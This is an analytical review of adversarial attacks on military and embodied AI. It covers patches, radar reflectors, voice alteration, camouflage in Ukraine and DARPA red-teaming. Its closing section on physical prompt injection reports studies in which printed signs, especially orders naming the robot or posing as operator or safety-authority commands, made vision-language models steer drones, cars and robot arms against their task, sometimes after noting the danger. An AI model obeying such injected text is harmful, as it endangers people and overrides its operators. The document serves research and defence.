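Printed patches have since had an effect from heights above RAND's 100 feet. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put patches on and around cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet). They had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. A roof patch the size of a large poster cut the detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20% and 34% of its normal level.

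Whether the detector misses such a car depends on the minimum confidence at which it reports an object. If the detector is normally 90% confident, the patch would lower that to between 18% and 31%. A system that reports everything above 50% would miss the car, while one with a 10% threshold would still report it but also raise more false alarms.

In the digital trials, strips of pattern on the ground around the car worked best, lowering the detector's confidence by up to 86%. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better because it stayed in view more consistently. An attacker who relies on simulation can therefore misjudge where to put a patch as well as how well it will work.

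To make their simulation more realistic, Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could produce and designed roof decals within that range. They also compared each decal with a control of the same size, and found that most of its apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the roof. The computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points on any detector. This supports RAND's view that ordinary concealment is often good enough, since an attacker who gains so little from the pattern might as well use a plain sheet.

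RAND's outdoor test detected no effect from the printed decals, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate that the simulation had predicted. It could rule out only rates above 13.3%. Other published successes are hard to apply to a battlefield for different reasons. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, reports "real-world tests" that used 1:24 scale model cars.

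### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

Even a patch that almost always works might not hide a moving vehicle for long, because video gives the detector many chances. Zhang and colleagues supposed that a patch fools the detector in 99% of frames. At 30 frames per second, the detector would then see the vehicle correctly once every

$$\frac{1}{0.01 \times 30} \approx 3.3 \text{ seconds}$$

They thought this was enough for a clever algorithm to reconstruct the vehicle's path. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 45 metres between sightings.

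The researchers assumed, in a note, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, but successive frames are too alike for that. Suppose instead that whether the patch works can change only when the drone's view of the vehicle changes. The patch still works 99% of the time overall.

| How long each result lasts | Average time between failures of the patch | Chance of staying hidden for a full minute |
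|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | about 1 in 70 million |
| One second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| Ten seconds | 17 minutes | 94% |
| One minute | 100 minutes | 99% |

The detector finds the vehicle in 1% of frames in every row, so RAND's figure is correct as a long-run average. But the argument holds only if those frames are spread out evenly. If they are bunched together, the vehicle can stay hidden for minutes at a time.

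In real tests, a detector's hits and misses do cluster. The patches on the Jeep failed above a certain height, and in the tests by Wang and colleagues, stickers hid a stop sign in nearly every frame at one distance and in few at another. This clustering can also work against the attacker. Once the drone climbs or turns to a view from which the patch fails, the detector gets a long run of correct frames and can follow the vehicle easily. An attacker who can't control the view is therefore still in a weak position, but the 3.3 seconds are a poor measure of how weak. Attackers can also target the tracker itself. Woo and Lee mention work on printed patches that disrupt both detecting objects and matching them from one frame to the next.

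### Reflectors on a radar image

Paint and printed patterns do little to a radar image. An attacker has to send energy back to the radar to change the image, and a cheap way to do this is with a corner reflector, which is three metal faces joined at right angles. A foot-wide reflector can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres, and its bright spot can cover whatever is next to it.

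Zhang and colleagues simulated the effect of reflectors on a detector that found military vehicles in radar images and sorted them into ten types. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on both locating a vehicle correctly and naming the right type. The detector scored 57 on the original images. Adding a reflector to the middle of each vehicle lowered the score to 32, while reflectors at random places in the scene made no difference. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56.

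The fall from 57 to 32 doesn't measure how many vehicles the detector missed, because the score also drops when it finds a vehicle but gives the wrong type. The recovery is also easier in a simulation, where the defender knows which trick to train against, than in a war, where someone first has to notice it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a software update could then take hours, but that the time to discover an attack depends partly on luck, especially when the sign of the attack is that nothing appears.

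Reflectors also have other drawbacks. Bright spots on a radar image usually indicate something man-made, so they could prompt the military to send a camera for a closer look. Several large reflectors might cover a scene completely, though the team didn't test this. An enemy with the right transmitter could instead put false information anywhere in the image. This would deceive human analysts as well as the AI, so the enemy wouldn't need an attack aimed at the AI.

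### Voices that a listener can still understand

For the intercepted messages, the enemy wants to stop the AI from identifying the speaker while its own people can still understand the speech. A speaker-identification model named the right person 82% of the time on average in recordings of 100 Chinese speakers. The researchers then compared an adversarial attack with three crude changes to the sound.

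| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

A recording with a lower sampling rate stores fewer measurements of the sound per second. Lowering the rate by just 10% seriously reduced the model's accuracy, and people couldn't hear the difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the adversarial attack was less effective than traditional methods even in the attacker's best case.

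But the team tested the computed noise on a model that identifies speakers, and the method used to compute it was designed to fool models that turn speech into text, so this was not the attacker's best case. Against its intended target, the method had succeeded every time. In one example, it made a transcription system write "continue forward" when the speaker had said "we plan on retreating". The comparison shows only that static and a lower sampling rate beat an attack computed for a different model.

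The stronger objection to the computed noise is that it didn't survive transmission. When the researchers sent recordings by radio, static prevented the AI from transcribing even the unaltered ones. They also cited a newer black-box attack, FAKEBOB, which had succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air, though typically in a quiet room with the microphone beside the loudspeaker. Speech was the only one of the three kinds of sensor for which they thought attacks on AI might be approaching practical use.

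### Combining the sensors

A patch on a roof does not fool a radar or change an intercepted message, so combining sensors (sensor fusion) should make an asset harder to hide. How much harder depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently. If the system takes a majority vote, the attacker must fool at least two, and the chance of that is still 50%, the same as with a single sensor. If one detection is enough to alert a person, the attacker must fool all three, and the chance drops to 12.5%.

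Zhang and colleagues argued from an accident rather than a test of a fusion system. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had a camera, radar and lidar. According to the researchers, two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path.

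The researchers concluded from the Uber accident that a fusion system should keep tracking an object even when the sensors disagree about what it is. That would also help against a patch that makes a detector classify a Jeep as a building. But nobody was attacking the Uber vehicle, so the accident doesn't show how well a well-designed fusion system would resist a deliberate attack, only how fusion can fail.

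A system that alerts a person after any single detection also passes on the false alarms of all three sensors. This makes decoys more attractive, because an enemy would have to fool only one sensor to waste a reviewer's time. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that each decoy the military recognises becomes a training example for the next version of its AI. Still, their finding that attacks on AI pose less risk than papers implied applies to hiding things, not to using many cheap decoys.

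### What the US military is testing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military, initially focused on defences. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) covered both altered data and physical patches. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, a DARPA official, as saying that a sticker might make an algorithm "misclassify that tank as a school bus". GARD was due to end in fiscal year 2024, and by then DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Other tools are public, and DARPA's *GARD* page lists a platform for testing defences and a set of pictures of physical patches.

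GARD did not settle whether the attacks work outside a laboratory, a question RAND had raised. In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a two-year programme to investigate this. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated these "theoretical" attacks in operational settings, so the risk to AI on the battlefield remains largely unknown. SABER pays for a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

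RAND excluded attacks that begin with a break-in, but SABER's red team may combine physical tricks with hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the AI malfunctions as a result. SABER's programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

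Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defined the score that the red team has to improve:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

*P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. A ground vehicle that averages 10 miles per hour normally and 7 under attack has a *P* of 0.7. For drones, performance is how often they complete their mission. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to be comparable with *P*, and the three θs are weights that add up to one. A higher *R* means a more effective red team. Each series of exercises has four experiments over nine months, and the goal is to raise *R* to 40% above its starting level by the fourth experiment.

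Most academic studies report only how often an attack works, so including time and cost is an improvement. But it also means that a higher score may not reflect a more damaging attack. For example, if all three quantities start at 0.7 with equal weights, *R* is about 1.43. A red team that halves its time and cost raises *R* by 50%, to 2.14, without slowing the vehicle any further. Readers would need *P* on its own to judge how vulnerable the vehicles are.

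As of early December 2026, no results from SABER appear to be public. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million the same month, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Bastian's plan allowed four months for preparation, nine for ground vehicles and nine for drones. If that schedule began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercises would end in about March 2027 and the drone exercises at the end of that year.

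These contracts are public evidence that the US military pays contractors to develop attacks on AI. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million SABER contract to lead the development of physical attack techniques. The stated purpose is to find weaknesses in American systems. A method that stops an American robot might also work on an enemy's, but the published descriptions of SABER don't mention using it that way.

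Researchers in Britain have done similar work at sea. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023) examined the AI of an experimental uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth operates for the Royal Navy. They reported that it was vulnerable to attacks ranging from poisoning to adversarial patches. To reduce the risk of damage, they tried some of the attacks on a smaller boat with a mock-up of the same software.

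Russian forces in Ukraine have tried camouflage against drones, and academics are openly designing patterns for soldiers to wear. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing meant to hide people from both drones and human observers. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that look like ordinary woodland, urban or desert camouflage but make detectors less likely to find the wearer. It calls such camouflage both a threat and a possible capability for friendly forces.

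## Tyres on bombers and striped trucks: deceiving machine vision in Ukraine

Since 2023, Russian forces have covered bombers with tyres, painted trucks in zebra stripes and dressed mannequins as soldiers, apparently to deceive machine vision, the software in Ukrainian weapons that identifies objects in camera images. Both sides keep details of the detectors and the results secret, so outsiders can see the disguises but mostly have to infer their purpose and whether they work. The RAND team, by contrast, knew which detectors it was attacking and could check the results.

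### Tyres at a bomber base

Satellite images from late August 2023 showed coverings on the bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, and sharper images showed that the coverings were tyres. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, the military news site The War Zone counted at least eight bombers with tyres on top of the fuselage. Some also had tyres along the wings.

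The site inferred the purpose mainly from the timing. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, and first used it that way on 23 August. A Ukrainian official told The War Zone that the missile flies to the right area by GPS, then uses an infrared camera to look for a match with a stored picture of its target. Missiles that work this way generally abort the attack if they find no match, and a layer of tyres could break up an aircraft's outline in infrared. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base several times before, with no sign of tyres then.

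However, Engels-2 was beyond the adapted missile's reported range of about 250 miles, so Ukraine would have had to modify the missile further to reach the bombers there. Ground crews also had to remove the tyres before every flight, and the rubber could feed a fire started by a small drone. The War Zone acknowledged that the tyres might have another purpose and that their effectiveness was unknown.

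In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said at a public discussion of AI that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as confirmation of its theory in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). But Moore was illustrating a general weakness of vision models, and in the remarks the site quoted she did not describe any weapon that had failed to recognise a bomber. Her comment is good evidence that tyres can confuse some models, but weaker evidence that Russia put them there for that purpose.

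The tyres may not have been an attack on AI in the strict sense, because a missile can compare the scene with a stored picture without using a model that has learned from examples. Russia also painted the outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to lure missiles onto empty concrete. That could work whether or not the missile uses such a model.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with 117 drones it had hidden in trucks inside Russia. According to SBU figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases fresh video of Operation Spiderweb, teases 'new surprises'* (2025), the drones damaged 41 aircraft, including Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers, the two types that had tyres on them at Engels-2.

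The role of AI in the operation is less certain. The charity Dignitas Fund, in *Are we anywhere near Skynet-like drones swarming the frontlines?*, wrote that the drones locked onto bombers by "pre-trained shape recognition", and that AI steered them to chosen spots on the aircraft when the signal dropped. But it also wrote that there were hundreds of drones, which contradicts the SBU, so its account is weak evidence on its own. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's SBU releases new footage of Operation Spiderweb drone strike* (2025) describes a video that follows a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed, from take-off until it hits a bomber. The video is consistent with a human pilot choosing the target, though software could still have helped with the final approach.

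The tyres' effect would depend on what the software did. If it had to find a bomber by its shape, tyres on the wings could have made that harder. If a pilot picked out the aircraft and the software only kept the drone pointed at it, the tyres would hardly have mattered, because a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it. Ukrainian first-person-view drones with "last-mile targeting" work in the second way. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot clicks on a target, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the connection.

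We can't tell from the SBU's total of 41 aircraft whether the tyres worked. We would also need to know which aircraft had tyres on them, how many drones missed, and whether a person or software was steering each drone at the end of its flight.

### Stripes on the road to Crimea

In spring 2026, Ukraine stepped up its attacks on the trucks and fuel tankers that supply Russian forces, up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to Forces News, the Hornet navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and it sends pictures back to an operator. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it without further help. One person could therefore oversee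 several drones at once.

On 30 May, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported a Russian KamAZ truck with black and white stripes (Khomenko, *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*). More photographs followed within days. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns, one of roughly straight stripes and another of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels.

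Pro-Russian bloggers wrote that the paint was meant to confuse the AI in enemy drones, and one named the Hornet, according to a France 24 article that Modern Ghana also published as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The Russian site www1.ru gave the same explanation in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026). The evidence of intent is better than for the tyres, although it comes from bloggers and a news site, not from the Russian military.

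The stripes resemble "dazzle" camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Before firing a torpedo, a German submarine crew had to estimate a ship's speed and heading from cues such as mast height and the angle of the bow. Wilkinson's patterns made those estimates harder without hiding the ship. Defense Express pointed out that AI recognition does not rely on the same measurements. Dazzle's record at sea is therefore a poor guide to whether stripes protect a truck from a drone.

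### A gap in the training data

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes should make a detector less accurate if its training pictures include no striped trucks. The detector would have learned to associate Russian trucks with features such as dark green paint and the white "Z" that marks vehicles in the invasion. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that the stripes push the trucks out of distribution, meaning outside the range of examples the detector was trained on.

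The stripes only make the truck unfamiliar to the model, whereas a computed adversarial patch pushes the model towards a particular mistake. The model might label the striped truck a building, detect nothing, or still recognise a truck, and the painter can't know which without testing the paint on the model.

Stripes are also much easier to make than a computed patch. A soldier can paint them with a brush, without a copy of the model or any computing. They may work against more models too, because most training data probably lacks striped trucks.

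But a striped truck still has a cab, wheels and a load bed, drives along a road and casts a truck's shadow. A detector that has learned to use these features could find it despite the stripes. In *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab calls models "brittle" when they rely on very specific features, but outsiders don't know how brittle Ukraine's models are. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage, but he declined to give details.

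Developers could make a detector less sensitive to paint by letting it accept a wider range of vehicles. De Cubber warned against going too far, because a detector trained on military buses should not also pick out school buses. A detector that accepts a narrower range is safer for civilians but easier to evade with an unusual paint job.

### Retraining and repainting

Ukraine can respond by collecting pictures of striped trucks, labelling them and retraining its models. Humphreys estimated that this would take thousands of images, and pointed out that Russia could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to repeat the work. Moore had described the same problem with tyres, saying that most of the effort is wasted if retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. She wanted soldiers near the front to be able to label new pictures themselves and get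 a model retrained.

The outcome depends on how quickly each side reacts. Suppose a new pattern fools the drones completely until a retrained model reaches them, which takes a time *r*. Russia then takes a time *p* to notice and repaint its trucks. The share of the time during which the trucks are protected is

$$\frac{r}{r+p}$$

With Moore's figures of six months and one day, this comes to more than 99%. If Ukraine needs one week and Russia needs three, it falls to 25%.

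Painting one truck is quick, but repainting a fleet takes many people. A developer can copy a new model to every drone that runs the same software. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Ukrainian companies developing AI software that works on several kinds of drone. Shared software makes updates easier, but a pattern that fools one type of drone may also fool the others. Russia also has difficulty finding out when a pattern has stopped working, because it can't tell from a burnt-out truck whether software or a person spotted the vehicle.

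The formula assumes that each new pattern is as unfamiliar to the model as the last. Developers can try to make new patterns less unfamiliar by training the model on computer-rendered trucks with thousands of random paint schemes, so that it learns to ignore paint. Newdick noted that developers can train models quickly in a digital environment, but thought it unclear how hard it would be to prepare for an unlimited number of patterns.

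Retraining could also turn the stripes into a disadvantage. Newdick pointed out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, so developers could train a drone to search for the pattern. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert at a Ukrainian defence company, made the same argument in 24 Канал's *Помогают украинским дронам* ("They help Ukrainian drones", 2026). But Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag things that merely resemble it, such as the logo on a civilian vehicle.

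The swirling pattern is more likely to be the work of a different unit than an early sign of this cycle. RFE/RL suggested it might be such a sign because it appeared after the zebra stripes, but Newdick's article of 1 June already showed both patterns. That was two days after the report by Defense Express, which would have left almost no time for Ukraine to retrain and Russia to respond.

The Russians soon tried another kind of repainting. On 8 June, the monitoring project Krymskyi Veter reported that a military Ural truck in occupied Crimea now looked like a commercial dump truck. Khomenko writes in *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* that the driver wore civilian clothes, though the truck still had military number plates. Stripes make a truck look unlike anything in the training data, whereas this disguise makes it look like the civilian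 trucks that a drone should ignore. It can also fool a human operator. Retraining the model to counter it is dangerous, because if Ukraine's developers labelled such vehicles as targets, the model might start to select real civilian trucks, which would raise legal and moral problems.

### Operators and thermal cameras

A person can recognise a striped truck at once, and the stripes make it easier to spot than a green one. Newdick therefore thought the paint was useful only where no Ukrainian was likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. The paint's usefulness depends on how much of the search Ukrainian operators leave to software.

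Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and strike targets on its own. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Janes (2026) quoted a source close to Perennial Autonomy as saying that with the Bumblebee, another of the company's drones, AI identifies possible targets and the operator chooses from them. The Radionavigation Lab wrote in July 2026 that remote operators still flew battlefield drones.

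Stripes could protect a truck even so, if a busy operator looks mainly at what the software has flagged. Let *a* be the chance that the software flags the truck, and *h* the chance that the operator notices it without a flag. The chance that one or the other finds it is

$$a + (1-a)h$$

No public data give these chances, so the table uses invented ones. It assumes that stripes cut *a* from 90% to 30%.

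| How closely the operator watches | Chance of noticing an unflagged truck | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one drone's video closely | 80% | 98% | 86% |
| Glances at video from many drones | 10% | 91% | 37% |
| No operator | 0% | 90% | 30% |

The operator would notice a striped truck more easily than a plain one, which would reduce the benefit further. But the stripes become more valuable as each operator handles more drones.

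Observers disagree about which part of the attack the stripes are meant to disrupt. One Russian blogger wrote that the Hornet uses AI in the last part of its flight, which would mean the stripes are meant to disrupt the final approach. Newdick thought they were probably meant to prevent detection during the search, which makes more sense. Once an operator has selected a truck, the software only has to find the same object in each new frame, without identifying it as a truck. Bold stripes may even make it easier to follow.

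Thermal cameras would make the paint less useful in either phase, because they record heat. Marijan said that stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relied on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the result would depend on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

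These objections don't apply to every drone. In *American Hornet*, the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi reports that the Hornet carries two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one facing down. Russian reports from early spring 2026 mentioned a thermal camera, but only as an experiment. Stripes might therefore work against the drone the Russians seem to have had in mind, at least until its makers change the cameras.

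### What changes when the drone flies closer

A surveillance drone can stay too high for its camera to resolve a printed patch, as happened in RAND's outdoor test, but an attack drone has to fly right up to its target, and its view gets sharper as it approaches.

According to Militarnyi, the Hornet's cameras let it acquire a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres at 400 metres, a stripe 30 centimetres wide spans only one and a half pixels, so much of the pattern blurs into grey. At 40 metres, each pixel would cover 2 centimetres and the stripe would span 15 pixels. The camera could then resolve a much finer pattern, including some computed patches that would have been useless at the start of the approach.

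Distance is therefore less of an obstacle to deceiving an attack drone than to deceiving a surveillance aircraft. But the pattern may become clear too late. If the operator chose the truck from 400 metres away, the software no longer has to recognise it at 40 metres. A sharp pattern at close range would matter more against a drone that searches without an operator, or one that checks during the approach that its target is still a military vehicle. Such a drone would also see the wheels, cab and cargo more clearly, and stripes don't disguise those.

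### Have the stripes saved any trucks?

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how well the stripes work, or footage that clearly shows a drone hitting or ignoring a striped truck. The www1.ru report on the paint noted that there was no information on its effectiveness in real conditions. One of the Russian bloggers thought it unlikely to have any effect on modern AI and wrote that only combat would show whether it worked. He was guessing, though he had no obvious reason to play down his own side's idea.

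Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, was more certain that the striped vehicles were still easy targets. In United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he promised to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He was speaking on 3 June, only days after the first photographs, and gave no figures. He also had good reason to tell the Russians that their paint was useless even if it worked.

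Footage would be hard to interpret in any case. Ukrainian units have every reason to publish their successful strikes, while a drone that flies past a truck without flagging it produces nothing worth publishing. A video of a burning striped truck would show that the paint hadn't saved it, but the operator might have spotted the truck without help from AI. Misses can also have causes other than the paint. Militarnyi mentions reports of Hornets missing their targets but attributes the misses to small obstacles and limits on how sharply the drone could turn.

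Better evidence would come from comparing how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads during the same weeks. Ukraine could also run its own detectors on pictures of both. Researchers elsewhere could try this with public detectors and the published photographs, but the tests on commercial cars showed that results from one model can be a poor guide to those of another.

Russia's later behaviour is weak evidence of whether the paint worked. In its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 20, 2026*, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported that armed teams were now accompanying fuel tankers to Crimea and that Ukrainian strikes on the supply routes were continuing. Paint had evidently not stopped the strikes by then. It may still have helped, since an army under such pressure would want escorts even if stripes had saved some of its trucks.

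### Mannequins by the roadside

In November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of mannequins in military gear at improvised positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), the mannequins imitated the mobile teams that defend supply routes against drones. The channel's analysts thought the decoys were "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves.

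As with the tyres, observers inferred the mannequins' purpose from what they saw. The mannequins could be useful even if no Ukrainian drone had any AI, because a human operator watching blurry video might also waste a drone on one. Ukrainian drone operators had been attacking the real teams since at least May.

If a mannequin in uniform is meant to fool AI, it does so by resembling the soldiers in the model's training examples, whereas stripes make a real truck look unlike the trucks in them. Retraining a model to ignore mannequins is harder than retraining it to recognise striped trucks, because it may also start to ignore soldiers who are standing still.

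General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in August 2024 that advanced algorithms would immediately dismiss a crude decoy such as an inflatable fighter jet. He thought good decoys would have to imitate a real target's signature and pattern of activity. A simple mannequin does neither, since it has no body heat and doesn't move. A drone could detect the missing heat with a thermal camera, or the lack of movement if it had time to circle and watch before attacking.

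## Printed signs that give orders to robots and drones

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. When such a model steers a robot, car or drone, words in front of the camera can act as commands. For example, someone might hold up a sign ordering a police drone to give up its search. This is physical prompt injection, which uses a printed sign where other prompt injections use an email or a web page. Stripes painted on a truck can only make a detector misidentify the truck, because detectors don't follow instructions.

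### From the camera to the wheels

The language model usually doesn't move the machine itself. It writes a plan or a short command, such as "brake", and an ordinary controller carries it out. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the model's part as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here *I* is the camera image, and *p* is the prompt, the developer's or operator's text describing the task. The vision encoder *f*ᵥ and the tokenizer *f*ₜ convert the image and the prompt into numbers of the same form. The language model *f*ₗ combines them and outputs the command *y*.

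The model receives the printed words as part of *I*. As in other prompt injections, nothing firmly separates them from the real instructions, so the model has to infer from context whether to follow them. If it wrongly follows them, the controller receives a valid command and executes it. The attacker needs no access to the camera or the network. Smart glasses are vulnerable to the same attack, but a person, not a controller, acts on the model's answer. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines this version.

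Designers can't train a robot for every situation it will meet, so they want machines to read signs. A car, for example, should follow the signs that road workers hold up. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out that the same instruction to turn right could lead a car around a roadblock or off a cliff.

### The CHAI experiments

CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that controls a physical machine. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where most of the team works, called the study the first academic exploration of this threat. The researchers attacked three systems:

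- A drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two rooftops. The attacker's sign is on the crowded one.
- DriveLM, a research system for self-driving cars, questions a model about the views from six cameras and then chooses an action, such as braking for pedestrians.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, searches for a police car. The attacker puts lettering on an ordinary car.

Each system ran on GPT-4o, a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024, or on InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The attack was black-box, meaning it did not use the model's internals, but the researchers could test their signs on the target model and knew the prompt it would receive.

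The researchers had a second language model propose short phrases, then told it which ones had worked so it could improve them. A search program then tried combinations of phrases and colours on many images at once. Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, good phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, while a poor phrase in optimised colours succeeded only 6.3% of the time. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%.

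The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the search had not used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
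| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer without any sign. In the driving task, the sign therefore added only about 18 percentage points.

In the first three tasks, the team inserted the signs digitally into simulated scenes or street photographs. For the last two rows, it printed them and used a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. The correct command was to stop, and the sign told the car to go on. The percentages count the model's commands in response to photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. The team didn't test a full-size car or a real drone. In a flight simulator, the drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on a roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs.

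GPT-4o's explanations show how the attack worked on the robot car. The model noted the obstacle and the risk of a collision, then took the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Better vision would not have prevented this mistake, because the model had already identified the danger.

### Why later success rates vary so much

An attacker may not know what the operator has asked the robot to do. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, designed signs that don't require this knowledge. They had noticed that models obey more readily when an order addresses them by name, so their signs named the robot. In tests with six models on a real ground vehicle, the signs succeeded between 80% and 98% of the time. The team counted a success whenever the model's answer contained the word the attacker wanted.

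Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested 20 unoptimised notes. They asked models to plan a robot arm's next move from photographs of a table with plastic fruit and vegetables. The notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as orders from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini between 57% and 80% of the time, depending on the command given to the robot.

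Nearly every successful attack left a trace, because the model mentioned the note when it explained its plan. The success rate is therefore roughly

$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{mention}) \times P(\text{obey} \mid \text{mention})$$

GPT-4o mentioned 35.1% of the notes and obeyed 76.7% of those, so it both mentioned and obeyed about 27% of all the notes. Gemini mentioned more notes (52.1%) but obeyed a smaller share of those it mentioned (56.4%). Qwen had the lowest rates for both, at 24.2% and 20.7%. A model may read a note and leave it out of its explanation, so the mention rate doesn't measure exactly what the model noticed.

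More detailed instructions did not protect the robot. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the operator's command spelled out the full sorting rule, compared with 21% for the simplest command. Notes that proposed a different rule worked only with the detailed command, which gave them a rule to replace.

Several of these studies tested GPT-4o, so their results can be set side by side.

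| Study | What GPT-4o controlled | Text in the scene | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | A ground vehicle | Order that named the robot | 95% |
| Burbano and colleagues | A small robot car | Optimised words and colours | 88–93% |
| Samarakoon and colleagues | Plans for a robot arm | 20 notes, not optimised | 27% |
| Chang and colleagues | Image-editing software | Plain text in a corner of the picture | 8% |

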